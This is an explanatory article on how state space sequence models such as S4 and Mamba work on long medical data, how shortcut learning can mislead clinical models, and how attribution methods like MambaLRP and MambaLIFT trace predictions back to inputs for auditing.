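# Explaining and auditing state space sequence models in clinical settings

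## What is a state space sequence model, and why is test accuracy not enough in medicine?

A state space sequence model (SSM) is a neural network that reads a long input one element at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The input might be the voltage samples of a heart tracing, the coded events in a patient's hospital record, or the patches of a scan laid out in a row. The summary, called the hidden state, is a fixed-length list of numbers, however long the input is.

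State space equations are an old tool of control theory. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) turned them into a practical deep learning layer called S4. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) let the layer's parameters change with the input, and most recent medical work builds on that design. The newest version is *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, March 2026). The main rival is the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. The computation it needs grows much faster with input length than a state space model's does.

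### The recurrence

Two equations define the layer:

h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t of the sequence, a single number for each channel. The hidden state h_t is a column of N numbers, all zero at the start. The matrix Ā_t sets how much of the old state carries over to the next step, B̄_t sets how the new input changes the state, and C_t maps the state to the output y_t. A layer with D channels runs D copies of this side by side, so its full state holds D × N numbers. N can be small. Mehari and Strodthoff (2022) chose N = 8 for ECG recordings in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art for ECG Analysis through Structured State Space Models*. In Mamba the matrix Ā_t is diagonal, so each number in a channel's state decays at its own rate and does not mix with the others.

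The bars mark quantities that come from a continuous-time equation, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t). The layer applies this equation to separate samples by using a step size Δ and computing Ā = exp(ΔA). If the state is a single number and A = −1, then Ā = e^(−Δ). With Δ = 0.1, the layer keeps 90% of the old state after one step and 37% after ten. With Δ = 2, it keeps 14% after one step and less than 2% after two.

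The same Δ sets the weight of the new input. If B = 1, Gu and Dao's published formula gives B̄ = 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 10% for the small step and 86% for the large one. The new state is then a weighted average of the old state and the new input, and a larger Δ replaces more of the old state. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code for Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 uses the simpler term ΔB, which makes the weights 0.1 and 2. The fraction of the old state that is kept does not change, but anyone who recomputes a layer by hand to check an explanation has to use the formula in the code, not the one in the paper.

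### Fixed parameters and input-dependent ones

S4 uses the same Ā, B̄ and C at every step, so the output at step t is a sum over all inputs so far, with the input at step j weighted by C Ā^(t−j) B̄. That weight depends on how long ago the input arrived, not on its value. The layer therefore amounts to sliding one fixed filter along the sequence (a convolution), which computers can do for all positions at once during training.

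In a selective SSM, the core of Mamba, the layer computes Δ, B and C from each input. A remains a learned constant, but Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) now varies with Δ_t. As an invented example, suppose a record holds one dangerously high potassium result followed by ten routine entries, and take A = −1 again. With a fixed Δ of 0.5, less than 1% of the potassium result remains after the ten entries. A fixed Δ of 0.01 would preserve 90% of the state over those entries, but the potassium result would enter with a weight of 1%, the same as every routine entry. A selective layer can use Δ = 2 for the potassium result and Δ = 0.01 for the rest, so the result enters with a weight of 86% and about 90% of that remains after the ten entries.

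Gu and Dao tested this ability with a synthetic task, Selective Copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens (units of input, such as words or coded medical events) placed at random distances among filler. In otherwise identical simple networks, the S4 layer reached 18.3% accuracy and the selective layer 97.0%. Inside the complete Mamba block, the S4 layer reached 56.4% and the selective layer 99.8%, so the surrounding parts help but do not replace selection.

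Selection makes the model harder to explain. After training, an S4 layer applies the same filter to every patient. In Mamba, the weight that links input j to output t is C_t Ā_t … Ā_(j+1) B̄_j. Every factor depends on the data, so an input affects the output both through its own value and by changing how the layer treats the rest of the record. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) had to handle this dependence in *MambaLRP*, a method for tracing Mamba's predictions back to its inputs.

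### Inside one Mamba block

A Mamba network stacks many copies of one block. Each block receives every element of the sequence as a vector of D numbers and processes it as follows.

1. **Projection.** Two linear maps turn the vector into two wider ones, each with 2D numbers in Gu and Dao's experiments. One goes down the main branch and the other down a side branch. Most of the block's parameters sit in these maps and in the one that narrows the result again at the end.
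2. **Short convolution.** On the main branch, a small filter mixes each element with the few that came just before it.
3. **SiLU.** This function multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. Large positive numbers pass almost unchanged (3 becomes 2.86) and negative ones shrink towards zero (−3 becomes −0.14).
4. **Selective SSM.** The recurrence runs along the sequence. Apart from the short convolution, it is the only place in the block where information moves from one position to another.
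5. **Multiplicative gate.** The side branch also passes through SiLU, and the block multiplies the SSM's output by the result. Where the gate is close to zero, almost nothing leaves the block at that step, even though the state may still hold the information for later.

A final linear map brings the result back to D numbers, and a residual connection adds the block's original input. The block's components vary between versions. Lahoti and colleagues changed the update rule, allowed complex numbers in the state and added bias terms. After these changes, the short convolution no longer helped, so they dropped it. An explanation method with a separate rule for each component needs to be checked again when the components change.

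### Linear cost and the fixed-size state

In a Transformer, every element exchanges information with every other through an operation called attention. A record of 1,000 events requires about a million pairwise comparisons, and a record of 10,000 events requires about a hundred million. An SSM makes one update per event, so a record ten times as long takes ten times as much computation. *EHRMAMBA* (Fallahpour, Alinoori and colleagues, 2024) gives this linear scaling as a reason for building a health-record model on Mamba. Patient histories run to thousands of tokens, a diagnosis near the beginning can bear on a visit decades later, and hospitals that must keep data on their own premises often lack the computing power a Transformer would need.

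A model whose computing time grows linearly with sequence length can still be slower than a Transformer at a given length. In the timings that Lahoti and colleagues report for language models, Mamba-2 took a third longer than an optimised Transformer to read 16,384 tokens. As the theory predicts, Mamba-2's reading time rose fourfold between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, while the Transformer's rose almost sixfold. Mamba-2 had a large advantage when the models also generated text, with the Transformer taking more than six times as long at the greatest length. Since a clinical classifier mostly reads, a hospital would do well to time both kinds of model on records of its usual length before counting on a gain in speed.

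A Transformer stores its whole input and can return to any part of it, whereas an SSM keeps only what fits in its state. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a model needs a state of about L · log₂ D bits to copy a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of size D. With a smaller state, it fails more than half the time. This limit alone is not very restrictive, since they calculate that a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In their experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, however, Transformers learned to copy strings from a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-state models needed. Pretrained Mamba models were also much worse than Transformers of similar size at finding a number in a phone book supplied with the question, although the Mamba models were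 better at predicting ordinary text.

It is debatable how much of this is a fundamental limit. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues suspected that training was partly responsible, and in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) they made copying and recall substantially easier to learn just by choosing better starting weights. But the gap with Transformers had not closed by 2026. On one test of extracting facts from semi-structured documents, Lahoti and colleagues measured 48.9 for a Transformer, 30.7 for Mamba-2 and 28.5 for Mamba-3. On a set of trivia questions, the three were within about three points of each other. They expect designers to use SSM layers mostly in hybrids, with an attention layer after every few SSM layers.

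These results all come from text or artificial strings, so they don't estimate error rates for patients, but they are relevant to how a clinical model can go wrong. EHRMamba computes each clinical prediction from the network's output at the last token of the record. An allergy recorded at the first visit can influence that output only if some trace of it survives every update in between. The model may therefore have lost the information by the time it makes a prediction, even though the allergy was in the input.

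### Research use and clinical use

Researchers have tried SSMs on most kinds of long medical data. For heart tracings, Mehari and Strodthoff used S4, and *Deviation-Aware Pretraining for Cardiovascular Disease Detection from Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses Mamba-2 in a first stage of training that needs no diagnoses. EHRMamba handles structured health records. The work on brain signals is the most varied. *Mentality* (2025) trained a Mamba-based model first to reconstruct electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings and then to detect seizures. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Convolutional, Mamba and Spiking Neural Network Architecture Search*, combined Mamba with two other network types to predict seizures before they start. *MEG-Mamba* (2026) applies Mamba-3 to recordings of the brain's magnetic field and lists five earlier Mamba models for EEG or functional MRI, one of them meant for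 real-time use. For scans, *NeuroMambaLLM* (2026), a study of functional MRI in autism, names SegMamba and U-Mamba, which outline structures in medical images. Wearable sensors also produce long signals, and an SSM's constant-size state would suit a small device, though this is inferred from the design rather than from test results.

These studies are research, and no clinician acts on the models' output. Mehari and Strodthoff used two public ECG collections; Fallahpour and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a single Boston hospital; and Yu and colleagues used two public EEG datasets and one private one. The patients had already been treated and their outcomes were known. Authorisation is a separate step, in which a regulator assesses a particular product for a particular purpose, and a good score on stored data does not replace it. The research is also at an early stage. *MedMamba*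 (2026) says the use of Mamba-based methods on medical time series "remains limited".

### Clever Hans

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a machine learning survey, describes Hans, a horse who became famous because he seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that he had learned to respond to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and he could not answer when he could not see a human face. Changing the test conditions revealed this, whereas more trials with the questioner in full view would only have added to his record of right answers.

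In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an image classifier that did the same with pictures of horses. They compared this older type of classifier with a deep neural network (neither was an SSM) on a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. The researchers then computed which pixels in individual images had contributed to the prediction "horse". For the neural network, these were the pixels showing the horse and its rider. For the older classifier, they were mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tag before. Cutting it out of horse pictures sharply lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The neural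 network also used an irrelevant cue, since its predictions for aeroplanes depended partly on the artificial padding at the image borders.

The source tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision. In the survey's formal definition, a correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Such correlations can exist in the world, like the water behind most photographs of waterbirds, or come from how the data was collected, as with the tags. The survey's medical examples are models for pneumonia and dementia that depended on features such as hospital identifiers or image quality. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. The ward where an ECG was recorded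 is a poor basis for diagnosing a heart attack, but it may be a good one for forecasting how many beds the hospital will need.

A shortcut does little visible harm as long as the data stay the same. It becomes a problem under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a revised coding system can each cause such a shift.

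A hypothetical model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. At hospital A, staff X-ray very ill patients at the bedside with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The model has learned to predict pneumonia whenever the mark is present and no pneumonia otherwise. Hospital B has the same share of pneumonia patients, but it uses its portable machine for half of all patients, regardless of how ill they are.

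| Test images | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, mark present | 190 | 100 |
| Pneumonia, no mark | 10 | 100 |
| No pneumonia, mark present | 40 | 400 |
| No pneumonia, no mark | 760 | 400 |
| Correct answers | 950 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. The AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the value for random guessing. A larger test set from hospital A would not have revealed the problem, because its images would carry the mark in the same proportions. A model that based its predictions on the lungs and was right for 88% of patients at both hospitals would have scored lower than the shortcut model at hospital A. At a third hospital whose machine prints no mark, the shortcut model would miss every case of pneumonia and still be 80% accurate, because 800 of the 1,000 patients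 do not have it.

Nothing about an SSM prevents this, and selection may make some shortcuts easy to use. A layer that can retain one potassium result through ten routine entries can retain a ward code or a hospital-specific abbreviation in the same way. For this reason, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue for examining Mamba models beyond their test accuracy, especially in medicine.

An audit is a planned examination of what a model relies on and when it fails. For the X-ray model, an auditor would start by mapping the pixels that influenced its answers, and the map might highlight the corner of the image. Such a map can be wrong even if it looks plausible to a radiologist, so the auditor also has to check whether it is faithful to what the model computed. One way is to erase the mark and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tags. This test doesn't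 show how many patients at hospital B would get a wrong answer. The auditor needs data from the new setting to find out whether performance survives a change of hospital, scanner, patient mix or year. Finally, the auditor must ask whether a clinician can trust the prediction for an individual patient, because a model that is right for nine patients in ten may give no indication of which predictions are wrong.

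## How can a Mamba prediction be traced back to its inputs?

An attribution method traces a prediction back to its inputs by giving each input element a score for its contribution. The scores usually explain the logit, the number a network computes for a class before converting it into a probability. In a model with one yes-or-no output, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and a logit of 2 to 88%. A positive score means the element raised the logit, and a negative score means the element lowered it.

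### Gradient × Input and the conservation requirement

The gradient ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the logit f changes when the input x_i changes slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by the input's value:

R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For a linear model, the scores add up exactly to the logit. If f = 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the scores are 6 and −1, and the logit is 5. In a deep network, the scores generally don't add up to the logit, because the rate of change can differ between the patient's actual values and zero.

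Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, starting with the whole logit as "relevance". It divides this among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and continues down to the inputs. In a linear layer, each lower unit's share is proportional to its contribution. If two lower units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. If they contributed 3 and −2.9, they receive 60 and −58, because the contributions nearly cancel and their sum is the denominator. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual remedy, a small constant added to the denominator, which keeps the shares stable but absorbs some of the relevance.

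These rules must conserve relevance, meaning that the total entering a layer from above must equal the total leaving it below, R(x) = R(y). If every layer does this, the input scores add up to the logit, and we can read each score as a share of it. A layer that creates or destroys relevance makes some inputs look more important than others for no good reason. Conservation alone does not make an explanation correct, since a method that assigned the whole logit to the first event of every record would also satisfy it.

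In networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, basic LRP and Gradient × Input give the same scores. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) states that this equivalence holds as the small constant in LRP's denominator shrinks to zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore began MambaLRP by applying Gradient × Input to Mamba and checking each component for conservation, which failed in three places.

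### Where conservation breaks in a Mamba block

**SiLU.** The function is y = x · σ(x), and its derivative has two terms, σ(x) + x · σ′(x). Multiplying by x gives

x · dy/dx = x · σ(x) + x² · σ′(x) = y + x² · σ′(x)

The last term is the error. At x = 1 the output is 0.731, but Gradient × Input gives 0.928. At x = −2 the score has the wrong sign, +0.182 for an output of −0.238. The error shrinks for inputs far from zero, where σ is almost flat. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues remove it by treating σ(x) as a constant in the backward pass. SiLU then behaves like multiplication by a fixed number, so the score at x = 1 equals the output, 0.731.

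**The selective SSM.** For a state of one number, the update is h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t, and both Ā_t and B̄_t depend on x_t. Applying Gradient × Input to x_t and h_(t−1) and adding the results gives

h_t + x_t · (∂Ā_t/∂x_t · h_(t−1) + ∂B̄_t/∂x_t · x_t)

The first term is the correct total. The second is an error that arises entirely because x_t also changes the layer's parameters, and C_t produces an error of the same type. Treating Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t as constants, fixed at the values they took for this patient, removes both errors. For the purpose of the explanation, the selective layer then becomes an ordinary linear recurrence, and each step divides the relevance of h_t between the old state and the new input in proportion to Ā_t h_(t−1) and B̄_t x_t. Relevance flows backwards through the record until all of it has been assigned to inputs. An early event receives little if later steps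 removed most of its contribution to the state.

The Mamba block multiplies the SSM's output by a gate that depends on the same input. After the first two repairs, both factors are linear in x. Suppose they are 2x and 3x, so their product is 6x². At x = 1 the output is 6, but the derivative is 12x, so Gradient × Input gives a relevance of 12, twice the output. Treating half of the product as constant halves the gradient and brings the total back to 6.

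Dividing the finished map by a correction factor would not be enough, because information can pass through the gates of many blocks or bypass them along the residual connections. A path through ten gates multiplies relevance by 1,024, while a path around them leaves it unchanged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same halving rule for Transformers with gated layers, for the same reason.

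Other ways of dividing relevance between the factors of a product also conserve it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that treating the gate as constant gives all the relevance to the other factor. Arras and colleagues prefer this "signal-take-all" rule for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older type of gated recurrent network. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects this rule for the gated attention of an MRI model, where both branches contribute to the result, and divides relevance according to the factors' absolute values. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) splits relevance evenly by default but finds that the best division varies with the task.

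For Mamba, the choice between an even split and signal-take-all affects how much credit goes to the current event. The side branch works on one position at a time, so an even split sends half of the product's relevance directly to that position. The other half goes through the SSM, which can spread it over earlier events. Signal-take-all would send all the relevance through the SSM. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the even split because it follows the direction of the gradient better. It also did better in their faithfulness tests, whereas Arras and colleagues had found that signal-take-all did better for LSTMs.

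*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) applies MambaLRP to chest X-rays, but its equation for the gate assigns all the relevance to one of the two factors, which differs from the published MambaLRP rule. Anyone comparing its X-ray maps with other MambaLRP results should check the code to see which rule produced the maps.

### Computing the explanation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reduce the whole procedure to two steps.

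1. Mark the chosen quantities as constants with the software's "detach" operation. These are σ(x) in each SiLU, the three SSM parameters and half of each gated product, plus similar changes in the normalisation layers. Detaching affects only the backward pass, so the prediction stays exactly the same.
2. Run the model forward once and backward once, and compute Gradient × Input.

The network represents each medical code as a vector, called its embedding, and this vector is the input in step 2. Adding up the scores of the vector's components gives one score per event, as Arras and colleagues do for words. For images, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also change the rule in the convolution layers to reduce noise, but the same change did not help their language models.

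The two passes take little time. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with fast GPU code, MambaLRP took 0.031 seconds for an average biography from a medical text collection, about the same as Gradient × Input. Memory is more of a constraint, because the backward pass uses stored activations, whose number grows with the length of the record. Recomputing some of them instead saves memory but takes extra time. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that receives only predictions from a vendor's server cannot run it.

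Even after the repairs, the scores do not quite add up to the logit. If a layer computes y = 2x + 1, then at x = 1 the output is 3, but the input accounts for only 2. The remaining 1 is a bias, a constant that the model learned in training and that does not depend on the patient's data. In the final layer, a bias can reflect how common the disease was in the training data. Arras and colleagues picture the bias as an extra unit with no units below it, so the relevance it receives cannot be passed back to the inputs.

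The size of the remainder depends on the architecture. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, adapted MambaLRP to VMamba, an image model with more additive constants than the one Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used. For the median image, the sum of the scores differed from the logit by 31% in the smaller VMamba model and 19% in the larger. With plain Gradient × Input, the difference exceeded 80% in both. An auditor can make the same comparison for a clinical model in a few minutes, and a large gap would be a reason not to read the scores as percentages of the prediction.

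### When an input acts by selection

MambaLRP restores conservation by treating the SSM parameters as constants. As a result, within the SSM, it credits an input for its own value but not for making the layer keep or discard other inputs.

Suppose a record has two entries. The first is a raised potassium result, which sets a one-number state to 2. The second is a code for spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium further. With A = −1, the layer uses a step size of 0.01 when it reads the drug code and keeps 99% of the state. The layer would have used a step size of 2 for a routine entry in the same position and kept 14%. The drug code adds nothing to the state, and the logit is the final state.

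MambaLRP attributes the entire logit of 1.98 to the potassium result and none of it to the drug code. But replacing the drug code with a routine entry lowers the logit to 0.27, a drop of 86%. A clinician who saw the attribution map would conclude that the drug code had no effect on the prediction, when the model would have retained little of the potassium result without it.

Gradient × Input gives the drug a score, but the scale is useless. If the step size falls linearly from 2 to 0.01 as the drug indicator goes from 0 to 1, the drug code scores 3.94 and the potassium result 1.98. These scores sum to 5.92, while the logit is only 1.98. The repair removes the excess, but it also removes the only trace of the drug's effect.

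The same thing happens when an input makes the model discard something. Suppose the second entry is instead a laboratory comment that the blood cells had burst in the tube, which falsely raises the potassium reading. The layer uses a step size of 2, and the logit falls to 0.27. MambaLRP assigns 0.27 to the potassium result and nothing to the comment, although the comment is why the model raised no alarm.

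In a full network, the drug code would probably get some credit in other ways, because it can add its own value to the state and MambaLRP assigns half of each gated product's relevance to the gate. MambaLRP may therefore understate the role of such an input without erasing it. The size of the understatement depends on how much the particular model relies on selection, which the relevance map doesn't show.

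Selection can arguably be left out of the explanation. Arras and colleagues argue that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. When they built a test in which an LSTM adds two marked numbers in a list, they avoided separate markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. In the toy record, too, one could say that the potassium result was the model's evidence and that the drug code only determined whether the model kept it. But a clinician who asks why the model raised an alarm probably wants to know about both. *RUDDER* (2018), which uses LSTMs to find the events responsible for a delayed reward, warns that a network may use its gates even though they receive no relevance, which can lead to inconsistencies. Its solution is to disconnect the gates from the external input, so that an input can enter the memory only through its value.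 Mamba can't use this solution, because a layer whose parameters ignore the input is no longer selective.

The influence of elapsed time is especially hard to trace in patient records. *TIDES* (2026) points out that Mamba's step size is a learned gate, not a measure of elapsed time, and that Mamba assumes evenly spaced inputs. The gap between two visits can therefore enter only as an additional input feature. If the model learns to forget old results after a long gap, the gap affects the prediction through the step size, and MambaLRP assigns the gap no relevance for that effect.

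Researchers face a similar choice with Transformers. A Transformer computes its attention weights, which determine how much each element draws from every other, by comparing two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares a method that treats these weights as constant with a variant that also propagates relevance through the queries and keys.

### MambaLIFT

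Kakati and Puhan's method, MambaLIFT, gives selection a share of the credit by changing what the scores explain. It compares the actual input x with a reference input x⁰, such as a plain grey image, and the scores add up to the difference between the two logits, f(x) − f(x⁰). A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels. MambaLIFT builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, and adds rules for the selective SSM.

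Here τ is the step size and Δ is a change from the reference, so Δx = x − x⁰. In the backward pass, each quantity in the network receives a multiplier m, and its relevance is m · Δx. The relevances of each operation's inputs must add up to the relevance of its output, which is a local form of conservation. For a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one variable, such as SiLU, it is the ratio Δy/Δx. If the reference value is 0 and the actual value is 1, SiLU's multiplier is 0.731, the same as in MambaLRP.

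For a product y = ab, both factors may change at once, and the joint change ΔaΔb belongs to neither alone. MambaLIFT divides it equally:

R_a = b⁰Δa + ½ΔaΔb

R_b = a⁰Δb + ½ΔaΔb

If a goes from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 3, their product rises by 5, of which 2 is attributed to a and 3 to b. If both start at 0, half the increase is attributed to each, which is MambaLRP's rule for the gate.

The SSM adds new information to the state through a product of three factors: the step size τ_t, the matrix B_t and the input u_t. For y = abc, the first factor receives

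R_a = b⁰c⁰Δa + ½c⁰ΔaΔb + ½b⁰ΔaΔc + ⅓ΔaΔbΔc

and the other two follow by swapping letters. Each factor keeps what its own change explains, half of each joint change with one other factor, and a third of the change that needs all three. This equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could switch from their reference values to their actual ones. The equality holds for this one product, not for the network as a whole.

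The three-factor rule is more complex than applying the two-factor rule twice, but its scores do not depend on how the factors are grouped. With the two-factor rule, if all three factors start at 0, the grouping (ab)c gives half of the result to c and a quarter each to a and b, while a(bc) gives half to a. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that LRP gave different scores to two small networks that have the same weights, compute the same function and differ only in the order of multiplication.

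The old state enters the next step through another product, Ā_t h_(t−1), so the two-factor rule applies again. The multiplier for the old state is Ā_t⁰ + ½ΔĀ_t, halfway between the reference retention and the actual one. In the reference for the toy record, the potassium result is normal (0 on the model's scale) and a routine entry replaces the drug code. The layer keeps 14% of the state in the reference and 99% in the actual record, so the multiplier is 0.56 and the rule attributes 1.13 to the potassium result. It attributes the other 0.85 to the retention factor, and through the step size to the drug code.

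MambaLIFT keeps several contributions separate on the way back:

- The transition, where the step size determines how much of the old state survives, is separate from the injection of new information. Because the step size plays a part in both, the method adds its two multipliers before following it back to the input.
- The input also has two routes for its own content. It can go through the state, or directly to the output along a skip connection.
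- B_t and C_t have their own shares. Together with the step size they make up the selection share.
- VMamba reads an image in four sequences, along the rows and the columns in both directions. Each scan has its own account until all four meet again at the same image position.

Relevance can also be divided by whether it leaves the state at the step where it entered or at a later step. Kakati and Puhan call the part that leaves later state memory. State memory regroups amounts that have already been counted, so adding it to them would count the same relevance twice.

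Each mechanism's share of the logit would show an auditor whether an X-ray model used a mark in the corner directly or carried information about it along the model's scan of the image to affect the reading of the lungs. But when Kakati and Puhan set individual mechanisms back to their reference values, the change in the logit matched the mechanism's share poorly, so a share is not a reliable measure of a mechanism's causal effect.

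The evidence is also limited to two versions of VMamba tested on everyday photographs. Both versions have a state of one number per channel and no output gate, whereas the ECG model of Mehari and Strodthoff used eight numbers per channel and the standard Mamba block has a gate. The two-factor rule could handle a gate in principle, but Kakati and Puhan leave larger states and gated versions to future work. MambaLIFT is also slow, partly because it uses higher-precision arithmetic. With one reference, it took 2.2 seconds per image on the smaller model, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

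### Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

Integrated Gradients is an older method that also uses a reference and works for any network with gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual input, then multiplies each input's average by the change in that input. In theory the scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x⁰), but the method approximates the average with a limited number of points. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 30 points in their comparisons and measured about 0.97 seconds per explanation. Since the method treats nothing as constant, its scores include the inputs' effects through selection. For medical records, however, the line passes through impossible inputs, such as a record with half a drug code.

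SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 30 copies, so the amount of computation was about the same. Averaging can remove random fluctuations from a map, but it does not correct the errors that SiLU, selection and gates introduce. In an ECG, the added noise may resemble artifacts from muscle activity or a loose electrode.

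The toy record shows how far the methods can differ. In this example, MambaLIFT and Integrated Gradients use the same reference, which has normal potassium and no drug code.

| Method | Potassium result | Drug code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.98 | 3.94 | 5.92 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| MambaLIFT | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.98 |

The last three methods all account for the logit of 1.98, but they differ on which entry mattered more. Conservation cannot resolve this difference, because neither entry could have produced the effect alone and each method divides it differently.

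### Choosing a reference input

The scores depend on which reference the record is compared with. If the reference for the toy record is the same patient without the drug, only the drug code differs, and it receives the whole difference of 1.71. If the reference is a patient on the same drug with normal potassium, the potassium result receives all 1.98. Both results are correct because they describe different comparisons. MambaLIFT always gives a score of zero to an element that is the same in the reference and the actual record, however much the model relies on it.

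Kakati and Puhan measured how much the choice of reference affects image maps. A black reference and one in the average colour led to almost the same logit difference (8.93 and 8.94), but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The share that MambaLIFT assigned to state memory was 10% with the average colour, 30% with random noise and 56% with a blurred copy of the image. For their main experiments, they averaged the maps from four random-noise images.

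They did not test ECGs or patient records, so the choice of a neutral input for those data has to rest on reasoning. A flat ECG is not neutral to a clinician, because it means a stopped heart or a disconnected lead. A model that never saw a flat line in training could give it almost any logit, and the same is true of random noise. The scores would then explain how far the prediction is from an arbitrary number.

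Normal ECGs make better references, provided they come from people of the patient's sex and similar age and were recorded on the same type of device. If the device differs, the scores will mix the effects of disease and equipment. Computing a map against each of several normal ECGs and averaging the maps is better than averaging the recordings first. Heartbeats in different recordings do not line up, so averaging them sample by sample would smear them towards a flat line.

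Comparing the current ECG with the patient's own earlier one would show what has changed, which cardiologists often want to know. But this raises the alignment problem again, because a slightly faster pulse shifts every beat, and the method would treat that shift as a change in the shape of the beats. One way to avoid this is to edit the current recording, for example by replacing only the segment after each main spike with the same segment from the earlier ECG. This keeps the heart rate and the rest of the signal the same.

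The reference for a patient record must have the same number of entries. An all-zero embedding corresponds to no medical code, and padding tokens, which fill up short records, may be just as unlike the training data when they appear in the middle of a history. Ordinary entries, such as a routine visit, are more realistic. For a laboratory result, the reference can be either a normal value or no test. A normal potassium value compares the patient's result with a healthy one, while "no potassium test" compares the patient with someone whose doctor saw no reason to order the test. In the second case, the scores also include any effect of the order itself on the prediction.

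The reference also needs values for the time gaps between events. If the question is about the events themselves, the reference should keep the patient's own gaps, because setting them to zero would place the whole medical history on one day.

In all these cases, it helps to use a reference that differs from the input in as few entries as possible. When only one entry differs, MambaLIFT and Integrated Gradients give the same scores, because there is no joint effect to divide. The more entries differ, the more the scores depend on the method's rule for dividing joint effects. A usable clinical explanation would therefore include the reference, the model's logit for it, and a check of whether the inputs keep the same ranking under a second reasonable reference.

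## What can be read from the model's internal state?

An attribution score links an entry in the record to the final logit, but it doesn't show how the model got from one to the other. To find out, researchers calculate how strongly each step of a sequence affects each later step, cut some of these connections to see how the prediction changes, or try to decode what the hidden state holds at a given moment. Nearly all of this work studies models of language or everyday photographs, so it applies to clinical models only by analogy.

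### Hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rewrote the selective SSM's recurrence as a table of weights. The weight of input j on output i is

α_(i,j) = C_i (Ā_i … Ā_(j+1)) B̄_j

Transformers also compute a weight for every pair of positions, which is why Ali and colleagues call this table hidden attention.

In a simple example, a record has three entries and the state is one number. The layer keeps 90% of the state at step 2 and 50% at step 3. It writes the three inputs to the state with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, and reads the state with C = 1, 1 and 2 at steps 1, 2 and 3.

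| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

If the inputs are 3, 1 and −1, the last output is 2.16 + 0.1 − 1 = 1.26, which matches the recurrence. In a Transformer, each row of weights usually adds up to 1 and contains no negative numbers. Here the last row adds up to 1.82, and a negative C would make its weights negative, so they can't be read as percentages.

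In the toy record with a potassium result and a drug code, selection lets the drug affect how much of the state survives. This effect is part of Ā_2, so the table includes it in the potassium result's weight and not in the drug's. An auditor would notice it only by comparing the tables for the record with and without the drug.

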